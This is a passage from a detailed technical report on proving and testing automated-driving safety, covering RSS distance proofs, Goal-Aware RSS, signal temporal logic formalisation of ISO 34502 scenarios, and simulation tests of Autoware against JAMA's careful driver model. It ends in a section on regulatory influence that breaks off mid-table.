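The simplest rule is for following another car in the same lane. Suppose the leader suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The follower takes a moment to react and, in the worst case, is accelerating during that time. It then brakes comfortably to a stop. The gap it needs is

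*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here *v* is the follower's speed, *u* the leader's speed, *ρ* the response time and *a* the follower's highest acceleration. The follower brakes at a rate of at least *b*, and the leader at a rate of at most *B*.

The table shows this calculation for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 3 m/s², and braking rates of 4 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader.

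| Part of the worst case | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Follower before it brakes, reaching 26.5 m/s | 25 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² | 12.9 m |
| Follower while braking | 26.5² / (2 × 4) | 87.8 m |
| Leader while braking | 25² / (2 × 8) | −39.1 m |
| Gap needed | | 61.6 m |

This shows only that the cars don't touch once they have stopped. The proof must also rule out an earlier collision, and Hasuo does this by comparing the two speeds. Because the leader brakes harder, the follower's speed relative to it can only rise while the leader is moving. The gap may widen at first, but once it starts to shrink, it never widens again. It is therefore smallest either at the start or when the follower stops, and the formula keeps it above zero at both moments.

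*Formal Verification of Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) lists the assumptions behind this guarantee. Both cars are points moving along a line. The leader never reverses and never brakes harder than the stated maximum. The follower reacts within the response time, accelerates no faster than the stated limit until then, and then brakes as required.

The proof therefore excludes a leader that stops instantly. Hasuo's example is a car hit by a comet, but a leader could also run into a stationary truck. A follower braking at 4 m/s² would then need about 101 meters to stop, more than the 61.6 meters it has. By braking at 8 m/s², it could still stop in about 57 meters. Keeping the RSS distance would therefore help even though the theorem doesn't cover this case.

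### Adding a goal

An automated car sometimes has to do more than avoid collisions. For example, if it has to hand over to a driver who doesn't respond, it should stop on the shoulder. Under the original RSS rules, a car in the far lane could keep a safe distance from everything around it and still never reach the shoulder, because traffic in the next lane blocks it. To get across, it has to plan several maneuvers ahead, perhaps speeding up now to make room for a lane change later.

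Hasuo's team, working with Mazda, developed an extension called Goal-Aware RSS for such cases. Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic*, treat a maneuver as a short program, such as "cruise for three seconds, then brake to 10 m/s". They can then reason about it with Floyd–Hoare logic, a classic method for proving programs correct. A statement in their version has the form

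{*P*} *α* {*Q*} : *S*.

It means if the precondition *P* is true when the maneuver *α* begins, the maneuver will finish, the postcondition *Q* will be true at the end, and *S* will be true throughout. For a car, *Q* is the goal of the maneuver and *S* is keeping the RSS distance from other cars.

Two of these statements can be chained if the first maneuver ends in a state where *Q* is true and the second requires *Q* at its start. Researchers can therefore prove the statement for each maneuver separately, starting from the last. They work out what each maneuver requires and make that part of the goal of the one before it.

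Ordinary programs change values in jumps, but a car's position changes continuously, so the team added differential equations to Floyd–Hoare logic and called the result differential Floyd–Hoare logic (dFHL). To prove that a braking step works, a researcher supplies an invariant, a variant and a terminator. The invariant is a statement that stays true throughout, such as "the gap is at least the RSS distance". The variant is a quantity that reaches zero when the step ends, here the car's speed. The terminator shows that the variant falls fast enough, here by 4 m/s every second, which rules out a speed that keeps halving and never reaches zero.

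### The pull-over, step by step

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, by Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), describes a simulation in which an automated car travels at 14 m/s in lane 1 and must cross lane 2 to stop on the shoulder 180 meters ahead. Three other cars travel at 10 m/s. Car A is right beside the automated car in lane 2, car B is 30 meters ahead in lane 2, and car C is 90 meters ahead in lane 1.

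The steps below come from *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024). For a numerical example, suppose that every car is 5 meters long, each lane change takes 3 seconds, and the braking rates are again 4 and 8 m/s². The paper leaves the response time out of the RSS distance, so the distance between two cars at 10 m/s is 6.25 meters. The table starts with the goal and lists the steps backward from it.

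| Step | Goal | Cars to keep a safe distance from | What must be true at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Stop | Standing at the 180 m mark | None | On the shoulder at 10 m/s, by 167.5 m |
| 3. Move to the shoulder | The start of step 4 | B | In lane 2 at 10 m/s, 6.25 m behind B, by 137.5 m |
| 2. Move to lane 2 | The start of step 3 | B and C | In lane 1 at 10 m/s, level with a gap that leaves 6.25 m to both A and B, by 107.5 m |
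| 1. Get ready to merge | The start of step 2 | C | Enough room and time to reach that position |

The car has to gain about 14 meters on A to be clear of it. If it holds 14 m/s for 3.1 seconds and then brakes to 10 m/s over one second, it gains that distance after traveling about 55 meters. B is then almost 16 meters ahead. All the conditions hold, and the car is ready more than 50 meters before it has to be.

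If the stopping point were only 120 meters away, the car would have to be ready by 47.5 meters, so the same plan would be too slow. The car could instead accelerate for 1.2 seconds and then brake, and be ready at about 45 meters. It could also slow down and merge behind A. The complete rule therefore has several branches. Its condition is that at least one branch is possible, and its response is to carry out that branch.

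The team's proof uses variables instead of these numbers, so it covers every combination of positions and speeds that meets the condition. Software checks each logical step, because people make mistakes in long derivations with many cases. The guarantee of reaching the shoulder depends on the strong assumption that the other cars stay in their lanes and hold constant speeds.

### A proved rule that supervises an unproved planner

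A car can use these rules to supervise unverified software, including neural networks. Hasuo recommends doing this with a design called the simplex architecture. A planner, which may contain neural networks, normally drives the car, and a much simpler fallback controller can carry out the proved response. A switch keeps checking the RSS condition. It gives control to the fallback controller when the condition is about to fail, and returns control to the planner once the condition holds with some margin.

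The proof doesn't depend on how the planner works. Whatever a neural network outputs, the car can't accelerate beyond its physical limit, so the situation can worsen only so much before the next check. If the switch allows for that, the fallback controller always takes over while it can still avoid a collision. The warehouse cart's laser scanner works on the same principle, but the ERATO project proves its claim as a theorem, while AIST asks developers only to show by established methods that the program is good enough.

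The timing of the switch from the planner to the fallback controller is a possible weak point. Kobayashi and colleagues note that the original Goal-Aware method covered the fallback controller but didn't prove the switch correct. They proved it correct using Event-B, a method in which engineers start from a simple model, add detail in stages and prove that each stage is consistent with the one before. They designed the switch on the assumption that the planner will accelerate as hard as possible for the next two cycles. In the last step of the pull-over, a car at 10 m/s needs 12.5 meters to stop. If the switch runs every 0.1 seconds, the car could travel another 2.1 meters and reach 10.6 m/s in two cycles, after which it would need 14.0 meters to stop. The fallback controller must therefore take over with at least 16.1 meters left.

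Eberhart and colleagues proved the whole design safe in an extended version of the team's logic. A car could keep switching between its two controllers and never reach the goal, so they either limit the number of switches or set a final deadline and a minimum time between switches.

### Results in simulation

Hasuo (2023), in *Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles*, compares three versions of a car in two pull-over cases.

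| | Planner alone | With the original RSS | With Goal-Aware RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Cuts in dangerously | Safe, but never reaches the shoulder | Brakes, merges behind the other car and reaches the shoulder |
| Case 2 | Reaches the shoulder safely but slowly | Reaches the shoulder safely but slowly | Accelerates, merges in front and reaches the shoulder |

The second case shows that proved rules need not make a car drive too cautiously. The car can accelerate into a gap because its rule already guarantees that the maneuver will work.

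Eberhart and colleagues then tested what happens when other cars don't hold their speed. They added the original RSS rule as a fallback to the goal-aware one. If another car brakes, the supervisor temporarily suspends the goal of reaching the shoulder and only avoids collisions. Their simulations had no collisions, and the car reached the shoulder in every setting where the other cars didn't brake. They describe two runs in which car B braked, both with the starting positions from the example above.

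| | Shorter braking | Longer braking |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping point | 180 m ahead | 120 m ahead |
| When B braked, at 3 m/s² | From 1.0 to 1.5 s | From 1.5 to 3.5 s |
| Resulting drop in B's speed | 1.5 m/s | 6 m/s |
| What the automated car did | Braked in lane 1, then went back to its plan and merged in front of A | Gave up that plan, braked and merged behind A |
| Reached the shoulder | Yes | Yes |

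The proof already guaranteed that there would be no collisions in any simulator that obeys the same assumptions, so their absence mainly shows that the team programmed the rules correctly. The two runs in the table are more interesting because the proof doesn't guarantee that a car will reach the shoulder after such an interruption. But Eberhart and colleagues picked out these runs as notable and don't give a success rate for runs in which other cars braked.

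The planner was a research prototype from Mazda, unrelated to its products. At each moment it generated many short candidate paths and chose the one with the best score. That is a good test of supervising an unverified planner, but not a neural network, which might propose stranger maneuvers and trigger the fallback much more often. More frequent fallbacks would make the ride worse without reducing safety in the model.

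### Perception errors and wrong parameters

The supervisor gets the other cars' positions and speeds from recognition software, which in most automated cars includes neural networks. The design therefore removes the need to verify the planning network, but not the recognition network. If the software fails to detect the car ahead or misreads a red light, the car can crash despite a valid proof.

Smaller errors also weaken the guarantee. The table shows how much distance the follower in the first example really needs if one of its values is wrong.

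| True situation | Gap really needed | Shortfall if the car keeps 61.6 m |
|---|---|---|
| The leader is traveling at 24 m/s, not 25 | 64.7 m | 3.1 m |
| The leader can brake at 10 m/s², not 8 | 69.4 m | 7.8 m |
| The follower takes 1 s to react, not 0.5 s | 85.4 m | 23.8 m |
| The follower can brake at only 3 m/s², not 4 | 90.9 m | 29.3 m |

All of these situations are plausible. Many modern cars can brake at about 10 m/s² on a dry road, and a slippery surface could easily reduce the follower's braking. Each shortfall leads to a crash only if the leader brakes as hard as it can and the follower doesn't brake harder than planned. But even without a crash, the proof no longer applies, and the supervisor cannot detect this.

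Hasuo expects traffic laws, regional customs and vehicle specifications to determine the values. He cites one set from a study of everyday driving, with a response time of 0.3 seconds and acceleration of up to 2 m/s². At 25 m/s, these values give a distance of about 50 meters instead of 61.6. The theorem holds for both sets, so a regulator can't use it to choose between them. The choice requires measurements of real brakes and traffic, like those JAMA collects for its driver model.

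A car can allow for measurement errors if it knows how large they may be. If the leader's measured speed could be off by 1 m/s and the measured gap by 2 meters, keeping a gap of 66.7 meters instead of 61.6 would restore the guarantee. This doesn't work when the car fails to detect another car, because there is no measurement to correct. Using a network's confidence scores or looking for contradictions between sensors may help, and Hasuo points to research on both, but neither method provides a proof.

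End-to-end driving makes this harder, because the supervisor then needs a separate system to tell it about the surrounding traffic.

### Drivers who break the rules

RSS proofs also assume that other drivers meet certain duties. In the cut-in used to illustrate JAMA's test, a car at 54 km/h moves in front of an automated car at 90 km/h. With the values from the first example, the RSS distance is about 87 meters, while JAMA's careful driver needs only about 23.5 meters. The RSS distance is so much longer because it allows for the slower car to brake hard at any moment and for the automated car to brake gently. JAMA's calculation assumes that the slower car keeps its speed and the careful driver brakes fully.

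If the other car cuts in 40 meters ahead, it breaks the RSS rule against reckless cutting in, so the proof no longer covers the automated car. JAMA's test would still require the automated car to avoid a crash. RSS includes an informal duty to avoid a crash whenever possible, but the following-distance theorem doesn't show that a car will fulfill it. A maker that used only the theorem could miss a range of crashes that an ordinary careful driver would prevent, so it still needs a test like JAMA's.

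The pull-over depends even more on other drivers' cooperation. A driver in lane 2 who sees a turn signal may speed up to close the gap. The collision-avoiding rule then takes over, and the car may end up stopped in a traffic lane. The proof assumes that nobody then hits it from behind. Eberhart and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that the automated car wouldn't be responsible for such a collision, which may be right in law but leaves the passengers in danger.

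*eRSS-RAMP* (Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2024) makes the related criticism that the RSS rules are rather rudimentary when drivers are unsure what others will do, especially when several cars have to cooperate to avoid an emergency. It proposes extended rules for merging and for evasive maneuvers.

### Too much caution, too few rules

A gap of 61.6 meters is about two and a half seconds of driving at 90 km/h. If every car in a lane kept it, only about 1,350 cars an hour could pass, while busy highway lanes often carry around 2,000. Other drivers would also move into the gap, and the automated car would have to slow down each time to restore it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves warned that interpreting a driver's duties too cautiously would cause automated cars to block traffic.

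Researchers have proposed several ways to loosen the rules. Hasuo mentions responses that allow swerving as well as braking, which would make shorter distances safe, and rules that take account of turn signals. *Safe and Personalizable Logical Guidance for Trajectory Planning of Autonomous Driving*, a 2024 paper, describes a variant of RSS that reduces the margins when the risk seems low. Smaller margins would make a car more useful but would no longer cover the original worst case. According to the same paper, many developers use RSS only as a final check. A planner that ignores RSS until then will probably trigger the check often, so building RSS into the planner should make driving smoother.

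Each type of situation also needs its own rule. NII estimated in 2022 that the team's method could produce one for a complex scenario in a few weeks, and Hasuo later put the work at about one person-month per scenario. At that rate, JAMA's 58 vehicle scenarios would take almost five person-years, which an industry could manage. The actual total would be much higher, because JAMA's categories are broad and Hasuo expects different traffic laws and customs to require different rules.

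Hasuo argues that the effort of proving rules is worthwhile because each proof stays valid, so the collection can only grow. Until a rule exists for a situation, the planner handles it without supervision. A car could therefore crash in an unusual situation that no proof covers, even if proofs cover most of its journey. This problem is smaller for a bus on a fixed route, because its operator can list the situations in advance.

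### Extensions and plans beyond the project

The team extended its method to intersections in *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023). It also worked with Mitsubishi Electric to write the traffic scenarios of ISO 34502 in temporal logic, using the RSS distance (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, 2024).

JST's *ERATO蓮尾メタ数理システムデザインプロジェクト中間評価②概要書* calls Goal-Aware RSS a breakthrough because it turns uncertainty about the system into a social contract. The evaluators also hoped that companies would form a consortium around the work. The project's ERATO funding was due to end in March 2022, but JST extended it by three years, choosing only this project out of three. JST grants such extensions only if the host institution plans a permanent framework for the research.

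By June 2024, Hasuo headed a research center at NII with seven researchers, six doctoral students and two programmers. His 2024 slides also mention a JST grant for work with partners in the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom, and a start-up the group planned to found in mid-2024. It isn't yet clear how far these plans have progressed since ERATO funding ended in March 2025.

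## Turning driving scenarios into tests a computer can check

Each of the ERATO project's proofs covers one kind of traffic situation, so carmakers still have to test the rest. ISO 34502 lists 24 kinds of dangerous highway traffic but describes them in English, which engineers can interpret differently. NII's *Mathematical Formulation of ISO 34502 Hazardous Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives the example of a "forcible lane change". One engineer might count any lane change that makes another driver brake, while another might count only those that leave a very short gap.

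Reimann and colleagues, the ERATO group that worked on this problem, compared several definitions of a cut-in and of a car slowing down ahead on the same drone recordings of German highways. One definition of a cut-in matched 144 events and another matched 9,364. For a car slowing down ahead, the counts ranged from 22 to 26,846. A carmaker and a regulator could therefore both follow the standard and disagree about which events it covers.

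When scenarios are described in English, engineers also have to write a new program for each one to find it in driving logs or recreate it in a simulator. Mitsubishi Electric suggested ISO 34502 as a case study, and the ERATO group translated the 24 scenarios into signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for describing how measured quantities change over time. Existing software can then use any STL formula to search logs or generate tests.

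### A cut-in as a formula

STL adds time to ordinary logic. G[0, *t*] means "always during the next *t* seconds", and F[0, *t*] means "eventually, within *t* seconds". For example, G[0, 2](speed < 25) is true if the speed stays below 25 m/s for the next two seconds. F[0, 2](speed < 25) is true if the speed is below 25 m/s at least once in that time.

Suppose an automated car is traveling at 25 m/s and a car in the next lane at 20 m/s. Let *y* be how far the other car's edge has crossed the lane line, in meters, with negative values while it is still in its own lane. With the values that Reimann and colleagues chose for the RSS formula, the safe gap at these speeds is 56.2 meters. A simplified formula for a dangerous cut-in is then

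G[0, 1](*y* < 0) ∧ F[0, 4](*y* > 0 ∧ gap < 56.2),

where ∧ means "and". The other car has to stay in its own lane for the first second, and within four seconds it has to be over the line and too close. The positions below are invented.

| Time | *y* | Gap | Over the line and too close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | −1.0 m | 70 m | No |
| 1 s | −0.4 m | 65 m | No |
| 2 s | 0.6 m | 60 m | No |
| 3 s | 1.6 m | 55 m | Yes |
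| 4 s | 2.6 m | 50 m | Yes |

The first part of the formula is true because *y* is negative at 0 and 1 seconds. The second is true because the other car is over the line and too close at 3 seconds, so this is a dangerous cut-in. If the other car had started 80 meters ahead, the gap after four seconds would still be 60 meters, and the formula would be false. With a limit of five seconds instead of four, it would be true again. People can still disagree about which limit is right, but the limit is now a number that everyone can see.

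The real formulas are longer. Each requires a short safe period at the start, a type of road, certain starting positions and movements by the two cars, and then danger. Danger means the cars are closer than the RSS distance both along and across the road. Because these parts are separate, the group was able to write eight formulas for ordinary stretches of highway and reuse them for merges and exits.

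A precise formula can still describe the wrong traffic, so the group checked its drafts with its own tool, STL Debugger, which generates an example of traffic that satisfies a formula. For an early definition of danger, the tool generated two cars too far apart to affect each other. The early drafts also lacked the period of safety, so a recording that began with two cars already too close could match most of the scenarios. Generating examples is slow for complicated formulas. *Optimization-Based Model Checking and Trace Synthesis for Complex STL Specifications* (Sato, An and colleagues, 2024) presents a faster method, developed after existing tools performed poorly on formulas from an automotive safety standard.

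### Scoring near misses to find failures

Besides a yes-or-no answer, STL gives a numerical score, called robustness, that measures how close a run came to satisfying a formula. The score is positive if the formula is true and negative if it is false. For "gap < 56.2", the score is 56.2 minus the gap. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "always" takes the lowest score over the period, and "eventually" takes the highest.

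In the table, the first part of the formula scores 0.4, because *y* comes within 0.4 meters of the line during the first second. The second part scores 2.6, its value at 4 seconds, so the whole formula scores 0.4. The score is −3.8 if the other car starts 80 meters ahead, −1.8 at 78 meters, and 0.2 at 76 meters. A result of "false" at both 80 and 78 meters gives a program no basis for choosing between them, but the higher score at 78 meters indicates that it should try a shorter distance.

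The same method can find crashes. The requirement becomes that the gap always stays above zero, and a run's score is its smallest gap. Hasuo's *Formal Methods for Cyber-Physical Systems, at Work* describes a loop in which a program tries an input, observes how the system behaves, and chooses the next input that is likely to lower the score. If one cut-in leaves 9 meters and a slightly faster one leaves 5, the program tries an even faster one. This requires no information about the car's software.

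The search can get stuck at a near miss if every small change makes the run safer, even though a very different cut-in would cause a crash. Hasuo's group reduced this problem by dividing the possible inputs into regions. One algorithm decides which region to explore, and another looks for the lowest score within it.

The score can also steer the search away from the most dangerous traffic. The group's formula for danger requires the other car to be ahead and within a certain distance, say 60 meters, and it takes the lower of the scores for these two conditions. At a gap of 30 meters, both conditions score 30. At 5 meters, the first scores only 5, so the formula rates a much more dangerous situation as less dangerous. A search for the highest score would stop at 30 meters. Reimann and colleagues corrected this by using one divided by the gap, which keeps rising as the cars get closer.

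The ERATO project also developed methods to explain the crashes that a search finds, change the car's behavior to prevent them, and look for runs with no crash but unusually strong acceleration (NII, 2021).

### Checking the formulas against recorded traffic

Reimann and colleagues tested the formulas on the German drone recordings. They selected 32,398 cases in which two cars were at a safe distance for at least 0.6 seconds and then came closer than the RSS distance, and counted how many of these cases matched at least one formula.

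| Version of the formulas | Cases matched |
|---|---|
| Strict reading of ISO 34502 | 74.2% |
| Also counts cars that are speeding up or slowing down | 93.5% |
| Also allows more starting positions | 96.1% |

The large gain in the second row comes from an unclear point in the standard. ISO 34502 explains "deceleration" as a difference in speed between the two cars, so under a strict reading, the car ahead has to be slower. But suppose an automated car at 25 m/s follows another at 27 m/s, and the leader brakes to 26 m/s. The leader is still faster, yet the RSS distance has grown from about 36 to 39 meters. If the gap was 37 meters, the follower is now too close, but the strict formula doesn't count this case. The group recommends that the standard clarify its definitions, which is useful even to companies that never use STL.

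The 96.1% is weaker evidence than it looks. The group used the same definition of danger to select the cases and to write the formulas, so false alarms were impossible. No one had independently labeled which events were dangerous. The figure shows that the scenarios cover most violations of the RSS distance, but not that experienced drivers would consider those events dangerous. The test also left out trucks. It covered only seven of the 24 formulas because the recordings had no merges or exits and the software couldn't yet handle three cars.

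The formulas also don't separate scenarios well. A slower car that cuts in can match both "cut-in" and "deceleration", and many recorded cases matched several formulas. This overlap makes the counts for individual scenarios hard to interpret, though it doesn't matter if a company only wants to find dangerous moments in its logs.

### Autoware against the careful driver

Researchers at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (JAIST) applied a related method to Autoware, a complete open-source driving system that companies have adapted for self-driving taxis and buses. *From Simulation to Verification* (2026), a later paper from the same group, argues that traditional formal verification isn't feasible for systems of this size. The group therefore checks recordings of simulated drives.

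*A Runtime Verification Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems* describes three tools. The first is a scripting language for setting up traffic. The second records how every vehicle moved and what Autoware detected and planned. The third checks the recording against formulas in linear temporal logic, an older relative of STL that treats time as a series of steps. The result is certain for that recording but, unlike an ERATO proof, doesn't cover other drives.

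The study, published in May 2025, compared Autoware's July 2024 release with JAMA's careful driver model, whose performance JAMA treats as the minimum. JAIST's announcement, *New Verification Framework Uncovers Safety Lapses in Self-Driving System Autoware*, reports that Autoware did not consistently meet this minimum, especially at high speeds and when other cars moved sideways quickly. It doesn't give the number of runs or a failure rate. *Autoware Safety Analysis in cutin, cutout, and deceleration scenarios* (Tran, Tomita and Aoki, 2025) describes one crash of each kind. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from JAMA's constants.

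| Scenario | Speeds | Other car's movement | Available gap | Gap the careful driver needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | Autoware 30 km/h, other car 10 km/h | Moves in at 1.6 m/s | 11 m | About 11 m |
| Cut-out | Both 50 km/h | Moves out at 1.6 m/s, revealing a stopped car | 45.8 m to the stopped car | About 36 m |
| Deceleration | Both 20 km/h | Brakes at 1 G | 11.1 m | About 8 m |

The cut-in is almost exactly at the limit of what the careful driver could avoid, so a small change in the driver model could change whether that crash counts as avoidable. The other two crashes are harder to excuse, because the careful driver would have avoided them by meters.

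However, the last two tests were somewhat artificial. The scenarios call for a two-second gap, but Autoware usually keeps a longer one, so the researchers made a vehicle appear suddenly at the required distance. That may be unfair to Autoware, since its longer gap would often have prevented the situation, and it had to recognize a vehicle that hadn't been there a moment earlier.

JAIST attributes many of the failures to how Autoware predicted other cars' movements. It predicted that they would change lanes slowly, so it braked too late when one moved over fast. JAMA's driver model, which sets the standard, was also too slow in some fast cut-ins. The standard is therefore probably too lenient in such cases, and Autoware can still fall short of it.

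Surprisingly, Autoware generally did better with lidar alone than with lidar and cameras. In the deceleration example, it crashed only when it also used the cameras. The researchers suspect that the neural network for detecting objects in camera images made errors, which then disrupted the combined system. The simulator may have contributed too, if its images differ from the ones the network was trained on.

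*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) had already tested Autoware in this way, although Tran, Tomita and Aoki believed their study was the first. The earlier paper found the opposite fault, that Autoware was far too cautious about changing lanes itself. If a car in the other lane was approaching at 80 km/h, Autoware could require a gap of 313 meters.

### Benchmarks for oncoming traffic

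In all three JAIST scenarios, the other car travels in the same direction as Autoware. JAMA's grid also includes an oncoming car that makes a U-turn and one that swerves around an obstacle into the automated car's lane. But JAMA names these situations without specifying the movements, speeds or distances, so nobody could use its grid to decide whether a particular crash was preventable.

Tran, Riviere and colleagues filled this gap in 2026 with *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*. They also wanted to solve a more general problem, that searches for crashes often don't show whether the car could have avoided them. Ishikawa and others had earlier counted a crash as avoidable if different settings in the car's path planner would have prevented it. That definition works for only one planner, and it misses crashes caused by faulty recognition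 or the planner's basic logic.

The benchmarks use the careful driver instead. For a U-turn, the researchers calculate the oncoming car's path with its steering fully turned. They place the careful driver in the other car and vary the distance at which the U-turn starts in one-meter steps. In one case, with the careful driver at 20 km/h and the turning car at 10 km/h, the two collide if the U-turn starts 15 meters away but not if it starts 16 meters away. The researchers tested driving systems in scenarios where the careful driver only just avoids a collision, running each scenario three times.

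The tests covered Autoware's February 2025 release, the same release with an added emergency brake, and six end-to-end research systems. Of 426 runs, 176 ended in a crash.

| System | Crashes in U-turns | Crashes in swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 9 of 72 | 44 of 72 |
| Autoware with emergency brake | 0 of 30 | 3 of 72 |
| Six end-to-end systems | 31 of 72 | 89 of 108 |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the end-to-end systems drove at only 14 km/h, while Autoware drove at up to 40 km/h. At 14 km/h, Autoware crashed in 5 of 18 swerves. LAV, one of the end-to-end systems, didn't crash in any of the 18, and the other five crashed in all but one of their runs. These systems date from the early 2020s, so their results are weak evidence of how current commercial systems perform.

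In every scenario, at least one system avoided a crash in at least one run, which supports the claim that the crashes were avoidable. The choice of driver model is less well supported. JAMA measured its 0.4-second judgment time for cut-ins, and Tran and colleagues assume that it also applies to oncoming cars. They also assume that the driver notices the danger as soon as the oncoming car enters the driver's side of the road (for a U-turn) or the driver's own lane (for a swerve).

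Prediction errors again seem to be a main cause of Autoware's crashes. In one U-turn scenario, Autoware was traveling at 35 km/h. It located the oncoming car fairly accurately but predicted that the car would drive diagonally across the lanes and off the road. It corrected the prediction only 0.7 seconds before the crash, when it was less than 7 meters from the point of impact. With JAMA's braking values, it needed about 9 meters to stop.

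The emergency brake is much simpler. It estimates the time to a collision with each detected object and brakes hard if any estimate is below two seconds. It still depends on Autoware's recognition software to detect the objects, but it doesn't use Autoware's predictions of where they will go. Nobody has proved that it always works, and it failed in three swerves, but it prevented most of the crashes.

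### How much a pass depends on the test

A crash in one of these tests is fairly strong evidence of a problem, at least in the simulator, because anyone can check the criterion and replay the run. A pass is much weaker evidence of safety, because results can vary under the same conditions. In several scenarios, Autoware crashed in one or two of its three runs. A system that crashed 63% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing all three.

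With Autoware at 30 km/h and a swerving car at 10 km/h, all nine runs counted as safe, although the time to collision fell below 0.2 seconds in each and to 0.01 seconds in the closest. A numerical score, such as robustness in STL, would show how small these margins were.

Results can also change with the set-up. A University of Michigan group tested Autoware on 14 driving skills in simulation. Autoware failed the cut-in test in an early version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). In the later version, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, it passed without a crash, though it usually overreacted. The two versions used different numbers of cut-ins, so the change may be due to the tests as much as to the software. Autoware passed six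 of the 14 skills both times.

The Michigan study is the closest to an independent retest of JAIST's work, but it used different scenarios and judged cut-ins by how hard human drivers brake rather than by JAMA's model. The two groups agree about oncoming traffic. When an oncoming car moved partly into Autoware's lane, Autoware crashed in 71% of the Michigan runs.

JAIST has so far tested five of JAMA's situations, all on roads without intersections, and plans to add intersections and pedestrians. Its first scripting language supported only a few movements, such as following a lane or changing lanes, and adding a new one required rebuilding the simulator. The 2026 replacement lets testers write new movements in Python and start them when, for example, the car driven by Autoware exceeds 10 km/h.

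The Michigan group also looked for dangers that nobody had listed by having Autoware drive through simulated city traffic in which other cars sometimes behave dangerously. In these tests, Autoware stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts. The group reported the fault to Autoware's developers, who fixed it. JAIST's announcement doesn't mention any response from the developers to JAIST's findings.

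## How far the programs have shaped rules and standards

JAMA's careful driver model, which JAIST used to judge Autoware, also appears in an annex to UN Regulation 157. This is the clearest case of Japanese assurance work entering a legal text. Other claims of influence are harder to check. The best evidence is Japanese material in the rule. A seat on the committee is weaker evidence, since an expert can attend for years without changing the text. A program's own claim to have contributed is weaker still, because programs have to justify their funding.

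### Automated driving

Japan was well placed to influence Regulation 157 because it co-led the drafting group with Germany. The UN forum WP.29 adopted the regulation in June 2020, four months before JAMA published the first version of its framework. The adopted regulation already included the Japanese driver model, so the model must have come from the negotiators rather than from JAMA's publication.

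The UN accepted the model only as guidance. The binding text has its own formula for cut-ins, which applies at the moment the other car's wheel is 30 cm past the lane marking. The automated car must avoid a crash if the time to collision at that moment is more than

*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the closing speed in meters per second. At 10 m/s this comes to 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 meters. In the cut-in used earlier to illustrate JAMA's driver, the other car moves sideways at 1.5 m/s. If its wheel starts 0.8 meters from the line, it reaches that point after about 0.7 seconds, and the careful driver would then need a gap of about 16 meters. For a fast cut-in like this one, the binding rule is stricter than the Japanese model. That partly answers the objection that the model reacts too late to fast cut-ins, though only for lane-keeping systems. In slow cut-ins the model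 can be the stricter of the two, because the driver starts reacting before the other car reaches the line.

A later amendment added the Fuzzy Safety Model, which researchers at the European Commission developed. The regulation therefore includes Japan's model as one of two references, but does not use it as the threshold for passing.

The SAKURA Project says that it proposed ISO 34502 "in collaboration with each country" and contributed to international and domestic standards for lane-keeping systems. The structure of ISO 34502 supports the first claim, because the 2022 standard sorts hazards into perception, traffic and vehicle control, as JAMA was already doing in 2020. The JAMA document and the standard also share the phrase "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", but this is not evidence either way, since the phrase could have come from WP.29's 2019 text in both cases. SAKURA also worked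 with Germany's PEGASUS projects, so some of the ideas in the standard may have come from there. JAMA's scenarios for ordinary roads came out too late for the standard.

In a country that applies Regulation 157, a carmaker can't get approval to sell a lane-keeping system that fails its requirements. ISO 34502 is voluntary, but a carmaker that doesn't follow it will have to justify its tests to regulators in some other way.

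### International standards for AI in general

AIST's influence on general AI standards is less certain. 大岩 states that AIST contributed to ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety, which is plausible. The report's central scheme sorts AI technology into three classes by how far existing functional safety methods can deal with it, and separately grades how directly the AI affects safety. This scheme isn't AIST's and doesn't include AIST's seven safety levels.

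A technical report contains no requirements, so companies have nothing in it to comply with. The report's planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements. If it included AIST's evidence lists, a customer could require them in a contract by citing an international document. For now, the only source for AIST's part in this work is the program itself.

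The visible influence is that of the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for machine learning on Japanese guidance, rather than the reverse. The Japan AI Safety Institute's data quality guidebook lists 24 characteristics of good data, 15 from an older general standard and nine, including balance, diversity and representativeness, from ISO/IEC 5259. Those three resemble what AIST calls coverage and uniformity, but this doesn't show that AIST shaped the series, because many people who work with training data would arrive at similar ideas.

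Japanese participation in standards work is easier to establish than Japanese influence on it. Takamura (2025), in *適合性評価SWGの紹介*, lists his own work in SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee for AI, and he leads the Safety Institute's group on certification. AIST held an international symposium on AI standards in November 2025, and METI and the Safety Institute were among the opening speakers (AIST, 2025). AIST is also an observer in European standards work. Observers can follow drafts and warn Japanese companies early, but they can't vote, so this role is better evidence of access than of influence.

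### The AI Promotion Act and the business guidelines

Inside Japan, official documents cite the programs more often, but few of these documents bind anyone.

| Document | Whom it binds | Use of AIST's or QA4AI's work | If someone doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Promotion Act (2025) | Mainly the government; companies have a general duty to cooperate | Names neither | The government can investigate and advise, but there are no fines |
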